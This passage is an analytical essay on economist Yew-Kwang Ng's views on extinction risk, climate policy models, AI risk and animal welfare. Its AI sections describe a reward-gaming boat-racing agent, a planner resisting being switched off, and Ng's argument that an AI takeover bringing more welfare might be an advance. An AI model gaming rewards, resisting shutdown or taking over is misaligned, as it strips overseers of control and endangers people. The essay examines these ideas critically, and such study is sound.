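Ng expects future people to be much happier than we are, mainly because of two technologies. The first is electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that a rat would return to the place where it had received this stimulation. Ng argues that ordinary pleasures evolved to fade because this stops us from overeating, for example, but that no such limit evolved for direct brain stimulation because our ancestors never experienced it. He told Wiblin and Harris that the pleasure stays intense and that giving everyone a stimulation device could reduce depression, crime and drug use. The second technology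 is genetic engineering. Studies of twins suggest that each person's happiness varies around a level that depends largely on their genes, and Ng hopes that we could raise this level.

A rat that comes back for more stimulation clearly wants it but may enjoy it less than its behaviour suggests, so the behaviour is not conclusive. Ng himself insists on this difference between preference and happiness in people. He has also become more cautious about technologies for raising welfare. In 2010 he called the risks of genetic engineering negligible with adequate safeguards, but in his 2018 lecture he said that such technologies might also increase the risk of extinction. His main argument doesn't depend on these technologies.

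### The 2010 simulation

Ng built a small numerical model to show how much difference extinction makes. Utility from consumption *c* is

*u* = *A* + *c*^(1−η)/(1 − η),

with *A* = 1 and η = 2, which simplifies to 1 − 1/*c*. Consumption starts at 1, and utility from it can never exceed 1, however rich people become. Better technology and a larger population raise welfare further, by 1% a year in the first century, 0.1% in the second and 0.01% after that. Ng then compares business as usual with two climate policies, the first of which has no effect on extinction risk.

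| | Business as usual | Emission cuts, same risk | Stronger cuts, lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption growth, years 0–100 | 2% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Consumption growth, years 100–200 | 1% | 1.52% | 1.6% |
| Yearly extinction risk, years 0–100 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Yearly extinction risk, years 100–200 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Yearly extinction risk after year 200 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
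| Expected utility | 3,411.52 | 3,395.63 | 5,014.27 |

The first policy makes people slightly richer by year 200 than business as usual would, but it lowers expected utility because the gains go to people who are already about twenty times as rich as we are. The Stern Review's critics make this argument. The stronger policy costs more, leaving people about four times as rich as now after a century instead of more than seven times. But its expected utility is 47% higher than under business as usual, and nearly all of that utility comes after year 200.

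The whole gain comes from the assumption that stronger cuts lower the yearly risk by 0.01 percentage points from the second century onwards. With the same growth rates but no reduction in risk, the stronger policy would score about 3,389 and rank last. Ng calls the model illustrative. It shows that a small change in risk can outweigh a large change in consumption, but it gives no evidence that cutting emissions would change the risk by that amount. The yearly risks of 0.03% and 0.04% are also well above the 0.01% that he elsewhere treats as a ceiling.

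The model understates his case in one respect. At today's consumption, *u* is zero, which means life now is no better than not existing, contradicting the surveys he relies on. Setting *A* at 2, so that *u* is 1 today, would double the stronger policy's lead over business as usual.

His formulas also contain a mistake. They reset the weights for survival and growth to 1 at the start of each period, so getting through the second century safely adds nothing to the value of later centuries. Carrying the weights forward gives totals of about 9,625, 9,609 and 14,428, in the same order. But if the stronger policy lowered the risk only during the second century, and the risk then returned to 0.04%, the total would be about 9,690, less than 1% above business as usual. The large gain therefore depends on lowering the yearly risk for thousands of years. Climate policy could do this, because much of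 the carbon dioxide we emit will keep the planet warmer for that long. But Ng allows that somebody may invent a solution within about a century, in which case the benefit of acting now would end much sooner.

Ng repeats the exercise with growth from technology and population at 1.5%, 0.15% and 0.02%. He prints totals of 3,458.45, 3,316.75 and 9,860.98, but none equals the sum of its parts. For the first two cases, he also reuses the old figures for the period after year 200, although one of the parameters used to calculate them has changed. His formulas give about 5,084, 5,063 and 9,971. With these totals, the stronger policy's lead over business as usual rises from about 1,600 in the first run to about 4,900 in the second, rather than the 6,400 implied by the printed totals.

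### Exogenous and endogenous risk

The simulation lets policy change the risk of extinction, whereas the Stern Review and its critics took δ as given. Ng's 2016 paper in *Global Policy* develops this distinction. Exogenous risks, such as a collision with a huge comet, are largely beyond our control. They make every future benefit less likely, so they reduce how much we should sacrifice for the future. We can reduce endogenous risks, and the higher they are, the more danger there is to remove.

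Ng compares this to owning a house that may burn down. A greater danger of fire weakens the case for redecorating but strengthens the case for clearing a firebreak. A reviewer of his 2010 paper had pointed out that the usual approach, oddly, implies that low-lying island states should do less about climate change the more likely they are to disappear under the sea, because that risk raises their discount rate. Ng replies that this follows only if we treat cutting emissions like redecorating, as something that doesn't reduce the danger.

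Ng found that a higher probability of extinction can either raise or lower our willingness to reduce that probability. In his 2018 lecture, he explains that two effects oppose each other. A greater danger leaves more risk to remove, but it also shortens the future we can expect to protect, as in Thorstad's models.

A simple model, which is not Ng's own, shows when each effect wins. Let *e* be a constant yearly risk that we cannot change and *h* a constant yearly risk that we can. Without growth, the future is worth 1/(*e* + *h*) years of present welfare. Permanently cutting *h* by a small fraction *f* then adds approximately

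*fh*/(*e* + *h*)² years.

This rises with *h* until *h* equals *e*, and falls after that. The table shows the exact gains when *e* is 0.01% a year.

| Reducible risk *h* | Value of the future before the policy | Gain from cutting *h* by a tenth | Gain from removing *h* entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 9,091 years | 83 years | 909 years |
| 0.01% | 5,000 years | 263 years | 5,000 years |
| 0.1% | 909 years | 91 years | 9,091 years |
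| 1% | 99 years | 11 years | 9,901 years |

For a cut of size *f*, the gain peaks when *h* = *e*/√(1 − *f*), which is just above *e* for a cut of a tenth and about three times *e* for a cut of nine-tenths. If we can remove the risk completely, the gain keeps rising as *h* rises. The intuition about the firebreak is therefore right if the firebreak always works, but it can fail if the firebreak only helps a little.

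If climate change is less dangerous than all the threats we can't control combined, *h* is below *e*, and the case for cutting emissions gets stronger if climate change turns out to be more dangerous than we thought. That case always gets weaker if the other threats turn out to be worse.

### Does fear of extinction make people act less?

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They separate the yearly chance *m* that an individual dies from the yearly chance *M* that humanity goes extinct. A purely selfish person discounts the future for both. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves discounts only for *M* if the population is constant, because children replace those who die. If *m* is 1.25% and *M* is 0.1%, the selfish person's discount rate is about 1.35% and the other person's is 0.1%. Having children gives no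 protection against extinction, so a higher *M* makes everybody more impatient. Growiec and Prettner infer that it also weakens the incentive to invest in preventing extinction, and suggest this is one reason governments neglect such risks.

The model contains no investment that lowers *M*, so in Ng's terms it covers redecorating but not firebreaks. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge an exception if people believe a particular measure would work, and this covers every policy Ng recommends. Their argument is better as a warning about persuasion, since people who hear that we are doomed but do not believe anything will help may decide to enjoy the present.

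Even then, the effect looks small. If people raised their estimate of *M* from 0.01% to 0.18% a year, their discount rates would rise by only 0.17 percentage points. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which the average person discounted the future at about 33% a year. Ordinary impatience seems to explain much more of our neglect of the future than fear of extinction does.

### A climate model with extinction risk

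Ng wrote in 2010 that, to his knowledge, no analyst had allowed for the effect of climate policy on δ. In *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017) trace similar models, in which catastrophes permanently reduce welfare to zero, back to a 1976 paper by the economist Maureen Cropper. Their own contribution is to add extinction to a model of the climate and the economy. They start from the Stern Review's yearly extinction risk of 0.1% and add an amount *b* for each degree of warming beyond 1°C. They compare business as usual with two paths that limit warming to 3°C and 2°C.

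Their results support Ng's view of the discounting debate. Under the total view with η = 3, a value Ng thinks plausible, business as usual is best if warming has no effect on extinction risk, even though the model includes ordinary economic damage. The 2°C path becomes best if each degree of warming adds just one in ten million to the yearly risk. Because their baseline risk is ten times Ng's upper limit, this result does not depend on his optimism about how long humanity will last.

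Méjean and colleagues also find that the model has to cover at least 10,000 years. A shorter horizon leaves out much of the benefit of surviving and can wrongly favour business as usual. Ng makes the same criticism of studies that stop after a century or two.

Population ethics matters when the added risk is small. On the total view, the 2°C path is better at every value of η tested once each degree of warming adds one in a million to the yearly risk of extinction. On the average view, which maximises average welfare over everyone in the model, an added risk of one in 100,000 per degree is too small to favour that path when η is 2 or more, but one in 10,000 is enough. So Ng's claim that his argument still holds in a weaker form on the average view is true here only if warming is dangerous enough. Very high risks can also reverse the result, as in the simple model above. If each degree added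 more than 50 percentage points to the yearly risk, cutting emissions would no longer be worthwhile, because hardly anyone would live to benefit.

The argument's weakness is that nobody knows the value of *b*. Méjean and colleagues try values from one in ten million to one in a hundred without estimating which is right. When the choice of policy depends on a risk of one in ten million, side effects that change the risk of extinction by the same amount matter just as much. Slower growth could cancel the benefit if it made a nuclear war or a failed response to a pandemic even slightly more likely to end humanity. Ng thinks the side effects of climate policy are mostly good, and less air pollution is an obvious example, but he does not estimate how climate policy would affect other extinction risks.

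### Taxing emissions

The standard economic remedy for pollution, which the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in the early twentieth century, is a tax equal to the damage that an extra unit causes. That damage is hard to calculate for greenhouse gases, and harder still if it includes a small chance of extinction. In his 2018 lecture, Ng proposes the simpler rule that governments should, in most cases, tax emissions at no less than the marginal cost of abatement, which is what it costs to remove or prevent one more tonne. Governments can estimate this cost without knowing the full damage. If removing another tonne for $50 is worthwhile, that tonne would do at least $50 of damage, so a tax of $50 is not too high.

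Ng adds that the tax would more than pay for the abatement. Suppose firms emit 100 tonnes and the government removes 40 of them, with the most expensive tonne costing $50 to remove. A $50 tax on every tonne emitted raises $5,000, while the removal costs at most $2,000. This works when the government removes emissions after firms produce them. If firms cut their own emissions instead, they pay no tax on the tonnes they avoid, so revenue shrinks as emissions approach zero and may no longer cover the cost of abatement.

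The economist Ronald Coase objected to Pigou's approach in 1960, arguing that it may be better to let a firm pollute than to stop it. Ng replies that Coase compared only unlimited pollution with none. The first small reduction costs a polluter almost nothing but helps everyone else substantially, so some reduction is nearly always worthwhile. If a government uses tradable permits instead of a tax, Ng thinks it should not give them away, because that rewards firms for having polluted.

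The rule sets a minimum tax for whatever amount of abatement a government has chosen, but it doesn't determine that amount. The last tonne of abatement costs much more on a path to 2°C than on a path to 3°C, and choosing between these paths still requires an estimate of how much each degree of warming adds to the risk of extinction.

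## Artificial intelligence, other risks and how longtermists responded

To put climate change first, Ng has to compare it with the other dangers that policy might reduce. He did this in February 2018 in the first Atkinson Memorial Lecture at Oxford, which the journal *Global Policy* published in 2019. One of his hosts was the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Ng proposed that the world's two priorities should be reducing the risk of extinction and reducing the suffering of animals.

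### Which dangers come first

Ng largely sets natural risks aside. He cites an estimate that an asteroid big enough to cause worldwide damage, but not to threaten our survival, hits the Earth about once in 120,000 years. Even if every such asteroid killed everybody, the yearly risk would be about 0.0008%, less than a tenth of his 0.01% ceiling. He would pay for monitoring and research now and leave the rest to later generations with better technology.

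Three man-made risks worry him more: a nuclear war whose smoke blocks out the sun, artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), and catastrophic climate change. He puts climate change first, but argues only for ranking it above AI. He accepts that nuclear war is important but sets it aside for lack of time and expertise. Synthetic biology, which could produce new diseases, appears only in a footnote. When Wiblin asked about nuclear war, new diseases and AI, Ng told him and Harris that he needed to study them more and could change his mind.

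Ng's evidence on climate is mostly about how warming could cause more warming. Melting sea ice exposes dark water that absorbs more sunlight, drier forests burn and release carbon, and a warmer ocean may release methane from the seabed. He also cites a 2010 study by Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber, who found that strong warming could make large areas of land too hot and humid to live in. But other regions may still be habitable, so this doesn't give us a probability of extinction.

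Ng thinks we can act without one. He grants that the climate is probably not sensitive enough to carbon dioxide for the worst outcomes to occur, but says that even a 0.005% chance of excessive warming is unacceptable. He argues that if you heard there was a 1% chance of a bomb on your flight, you would change flights. But changing flights requires little sacrifice, and the analogy applies equally to any other danger that nobody can rule out, including AI.

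### Why Ng would leave AI for later

Ng begins by granting the worry that Bostrom set out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI that could repeatedly improve itself at machine speed might soon be far more capable than humans. If its goals conflicted with ours, it might destroy us as we destroy termites, or use our atoms to make paper clips because somebody had programmed it to make as many as possible.

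In 2018 Ng thought that machines were far from being able to improve themselves. He compared the AI of the time and of the near future to a hand calculator, because a program controls everything it does. The comparison was already poor, because in 2017 DeepMind had announced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and beat one of the strongest existing chess programs. Its programmers supplied the rules and a method of learning, but no strategy. Ng's view that self-improvement was far off was out of date by 2026, when the leading AI companies were using their own systems to write much of their code and do some of the research behind new models. People still direct that work, so it is not yet the runaway process Bostrom described.

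In his main argument, Ng suggests that only something with a mind can really have preferences or intentions, and that a chess program's "goal" of winning is different in kind from the goals of a being with feelings. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, had called the fear of conscious, evil machines a "top myth" and said the real danger was competent machines with the wrong goals. Ng answers that machines may have to be conscious to pose that danger, since a machine without feelings may be unable to want anything.

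Our safety depends on what a machine does, although whether it truly wants anything matters for its own welfare. Scientific American's *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous* makes this objection in its full title, which continues "Whether It's Conscious or Not". In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. We don't need to suppose that the program felt anything to explain why it did the wrong thing so persistently and well.

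Ng partly anticipates this by allowing that an unfeeling machine might have effective "motivation", as a guided missile does, and that somebody might program it badly. He expects people to prevent serious catastrophes of this kind more easily, but doesn't explain why. A missile has one narrow task and can't make a new plan when somebody interferes. A system that plans better than we do is harder to stop, even if it feels nothing, because it can't achieve its objective once we switch it off, and a good enough planner would take that into account.

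He also thinks that machines with feelings are at least many centuries away, if they are possible at all. He argues that we can't program feelings into a machine soon because we don't know how they arise in humans. But evolution produced feelings without anyone understanding how, and training can produce abilities that nobody designed. Our ignorance should therefore make us unsure when such machines will arrive, rather than confident that they are centuries away. 林 (2025), a professor at Peking University, calls consciousness an unsolved riddle in the introductory essay *人工意识* ("Artificial Consciousness"), and reports that most experts think today's chatbots are not conscious, while the public tends to think they are. The progress of AI since 2018 doesn't settle the matter, because writing code or doing research doesn't show that a system feels anything.

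Ng's own work on animals gives him less reason to be confident. In 1995 he proposed a field called welfare biology to study which species can feel, whether their lives are good on balance, and how to improve them. He told Wiblin and Harris that a species can't have feelings if its genes fix all its behaviour. He uses a comparison with a calculator to rule out feelings in machines in much the same way. A system that learns and adapts would pass this test, but that wouldn't prove that it has feelings, because Ng treats flexible behaviour as necessary for feeling, not sufficient.

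If machines did become conscious and more capable than us, Ng expects they would be kind. He relies on Peter Singer's "escalator of reasoning", the idea that reasoning leads societies to care about others whatever their species. People's moral concern has widened over time. But humans, though more capable than any other species on Earth, still keep chickens in cramped cages, as Ng complains in the same lecture. He also told Wiblin that he was "too selfish" to become a vegetarian.

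Ng writes that the problem is so important that we should take it seriously even if it has only a tiny chance of being relevant. Suppose there is a 1% chance that he is wrong about how safe AI is, and a 1% chance that AI will cause extinction if he is. The combined risk is one in 10,000, or 0.01%. If the future is worth 10,000 years of present welfare, the expected loss is one year of the world's present welfare. It is hard to see why he would call a 0.005% chance of excessive warming unacceptable but leave the risk from AI for later.

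These views of Ng's date from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots became widely used. *Happiness* (Ng 2022) has chapters on brain stimulation, genetic engineering and animal welfare, but none on AI.

### Side effects and the size of the risks

Ng has a better argument for putting climate change first, which doesn't depend on whether machines can have minds. He told Wiblin and Harris that preventing climate change is "99.999% likely" to have good effects in the medium term, even if warming would never have caused extinction, because it also reduces pollution. But emphasising the risk from AI might lead to what Holden Karnofsky called "premature/counterproductive regulation" and deprive us of some of AI's large benefits.

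On Ng's figures, this difference matters only if the risk from AI is very small. Suppose cleaner air made everyone 1% happier for a century, which is a generous assumption. That would be worth one year of present welfare, the same as removing a one in 10,000 risk of extinction. Delaying AI would also sacrifice less welfare than it might seem. If AI would permanently raise the world's welfare by half, waiting ten more years for it would lose the equivalent of five years of present welfare, out of a future worth 15,000. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about one in 3,000.

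Regulation that delays AI without making it safer would still be a pure loss. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, whom Yew-Kwang Ng quotes as comparing fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, thinks such regulation is a serious danger. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* reports his view that large companies are stirring up fear of extinction to get laws that would hurt their open-source competitors. He may be right about their motives, but those motives are not evidence of how large the risk is. The objection also doesn't apply to technical AI safety research, which need not delay anything. Karnofsky was steering a large grantmaker towards such research when he warned about regulation.

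Later estimates of the risks make Ng's ranking look weaker still. In his 2022 report *Climate Change and Longtermism*, John Halstead built several models of how warming could directly cause extinction and struggled to get the risk above one in 100,000 over all time. His best guess for the risk from indirect effects, such as a greater chance of war between major powers, was also about one in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above one in 1,000. In his 2020 book, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in 1,000 each from climate change and nuclear war, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, and one in ten from AI.

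If the direct risk from warming is one in 100,000, removing it entirely would be worth a tenth of a year of present welfare. That would barely offset giving up 1% of consumption for a century, even if the sacrifice made people only 0.1% less happy. The case for strong climate policy would then depend mainly on its ordinary benefits, or on the indirect risks being near the top of Halstead's range. Ord's figure for AI is a personal judgement and could be far too high. Even if the true risk were a hundredth of his figure, AI would still be as dangerous as he thinks climate change is.

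Many AI researchers and executives have also come to rank the risks differently from Ng. In 2023 a group of them, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", as MPR News reported in *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023). The statement doesn't mention climate change, though pandemics and nuclear war were only examples. It shows what informed people feared but gives no probabilities.

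To decide where to spend the next dollar, we would need to know how much a given effort lowers each risk. None of these figures give us that, and Ng doesn't estimate it for either climate change or AI.

### Would replacement by machines be a loss?

Ng's hedonism leads him to argue that if superintelligent machines could feel, their replacing us might be an advance, because they would probably be capable of enormous welfare in time. Many people who fear AI would reject this conclusion. Ng compares the change to the evolution of apes into humans, which he thinks altruistic apes should not have prevented even if they could have. He says we should stop AI from destroying welfare overall, but not prevent a takeover by an AI that would bring about more welfare.

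On this view, human extinction is bad because of the happiness that would be lost, so it need not be bad if other beings supply that happiness. Ng also accepts that a future of permanent great suffering would be worse than extinction, though he thinks it less likely. People who value art or friendship for their own sake could share his concern about extinction, but they may have to disagree that happy machines could make up for it, because a world of such machines might contain neither art nor friendship.

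The comparison with apes leaves out how the replacement happens. Our ancestors changed gradually over many generations, whereas an AI takeover might kill everyone alive. On the total view, a small gain in future welfare could outweigh those deaths. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, so killing them all would remove around 40 years of present welfare. If the future would have been worth 10,000 years of present welfare with us in it, successors who were 1% better off would add 100 years. Ng allows existing people to favour themselves, so he could excuse us for resisting, but he would still have to say that the takeover was for the best.

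Machine consciousness matters much more here than in Ng's argument about control. He expects unfeeling machines to be easier to manage, but if they replaced us, nothing would make up for the lost welfare. We also have no reliable way to tell whether a machine feels anything. Suppose our successors would have ten times our welfare if they can feel and none if they can't. Maximising expected welfare then favours them if the chance that they can feel is above 10%. If they would have a trillion times our welfare, any chance above one in a trillion would be enough, and we ought to make way for them even if they almost certainly feel nothing.

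This is the problem of tiny probabilities again, and Ng's best reply would be that we should wait until we know more. Spending a century finding out would mean giving up only about 1% of a future worth 10,000 years. But we would have to keep control of AI in the meantime, which is hard to do if we leave the problem largely for the future.

### Wild animals and the value of the living world

Counting the welfare of every being that can feel also raises doubt about whether survival is good. Ng ends his lecture by asking us not to "let the living world go extinct". Yet in his 1995 paper on welfare biology he argued that most animals suffer more than they enjoy. Most species produce far more young than can survive, so many animals die before they can enjoy much. If wild animals' suffering outweighs human happiness, the end of all life might seem an improvement.

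According to Wiblin and Harris, Ng answered that humans have an obligation to help these "unlucky cousins" but can't fully do so without first advancing economically, scientifically and ethically. In the lecture, he calls animal salvation one of humanity's missions and opposes rules on animal experiments so strict that they would hold back science.

This is a good answer if the alternative is that only humans die out, because the animals would go on suffering with nobody to help them. It is weaker if the alternative is the end of all life. Suppose human welfare is +1 a year, wild animals' welfare is −10, and help would raise the animals to zero. If help comes after 300 years, a future of 10,000 expected years is worth about +7,000. If it never comes, the future is worth −90,000. Survival is then better than the end of all life only if the chance that we eventually help is above about 93%.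 That threshold would be lower if humans were much happier and higher if animals suffered more.

Ng told Wiblin that his result depended on axioms that might be false. The difficulty also became less acute in 2019, when Zach Groff and Ng reported in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* that the 1995 model contained an error. Their corrected model no longer showed whether suffering or enjoyment predominates.

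Our treatment of farm animals gives some indication of whether a richer humanity would help wild ones. Ng thinks we could greatly reduce farm animals' suffering at little or no cost. If the law required every chicken farm to use larger cages, no farm would lose business to a crueller competitor. Prices would rise, but profits would eventually return to normal, and people in rich countries already eat more meat than is healthy. He blames the lack of reform largely on producers who wrongly expect to lose money. Even so, if people are slow to make changes that cost almost nothing, it is hard to be 93% confident that they will one day take on the much larger task of helping wild animals.

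### Ng and the longtermists

Economists mostly ignored Ng's argument about extinction. He told Wiblin and Harris that his seminars and papers on it had met no real opposition, and that most economists had probably not paid enough attention to the problem. The warmest response came from people who later called themselves longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. After his 2016 paper appeared, the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, wrote to congratulate him and invited him to a conference, but he declined because it was too far away. He sat on the advisory board of the Global Priorities Institute from 2018 to 2023.

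His interview with Wiblin appeared in July 2018 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Wiblin introduced him as someone who had independently invented and published many of effective altruism's central ideas years before the movement did. EA Forum's *Yew-Kwang Ng*, an entry in the movement's online reference work, calls him "a figure of central importance in the history of effective altruism". It credits him for his work on extinction, welfare biology, population ethics and the measurement of wellbeing.

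Ng had reached the same priorities on his own, and Wiblin asked him whether this suggested that they were the right ones. Ng agreed that it did to some extent. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ng had written a paper with Singer and spent years answering Parfit, and both philosophers strongly influenced effective altruism. People who start from similar premises about happiness and future generations will often reach similar conclusions.

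Wiblin told Ng that many people who accepted his argument about extinction worked mainly on nuclear war, new diseases and AI, because these dangers received less attention than climate change and an extra person might therefore achieve more. Ng replied that cutting pollution has side benefits. Those benefits are a reason for governments to cut emissions, but they don't address Wiblin's point about where one more person or dollar would do the most good.
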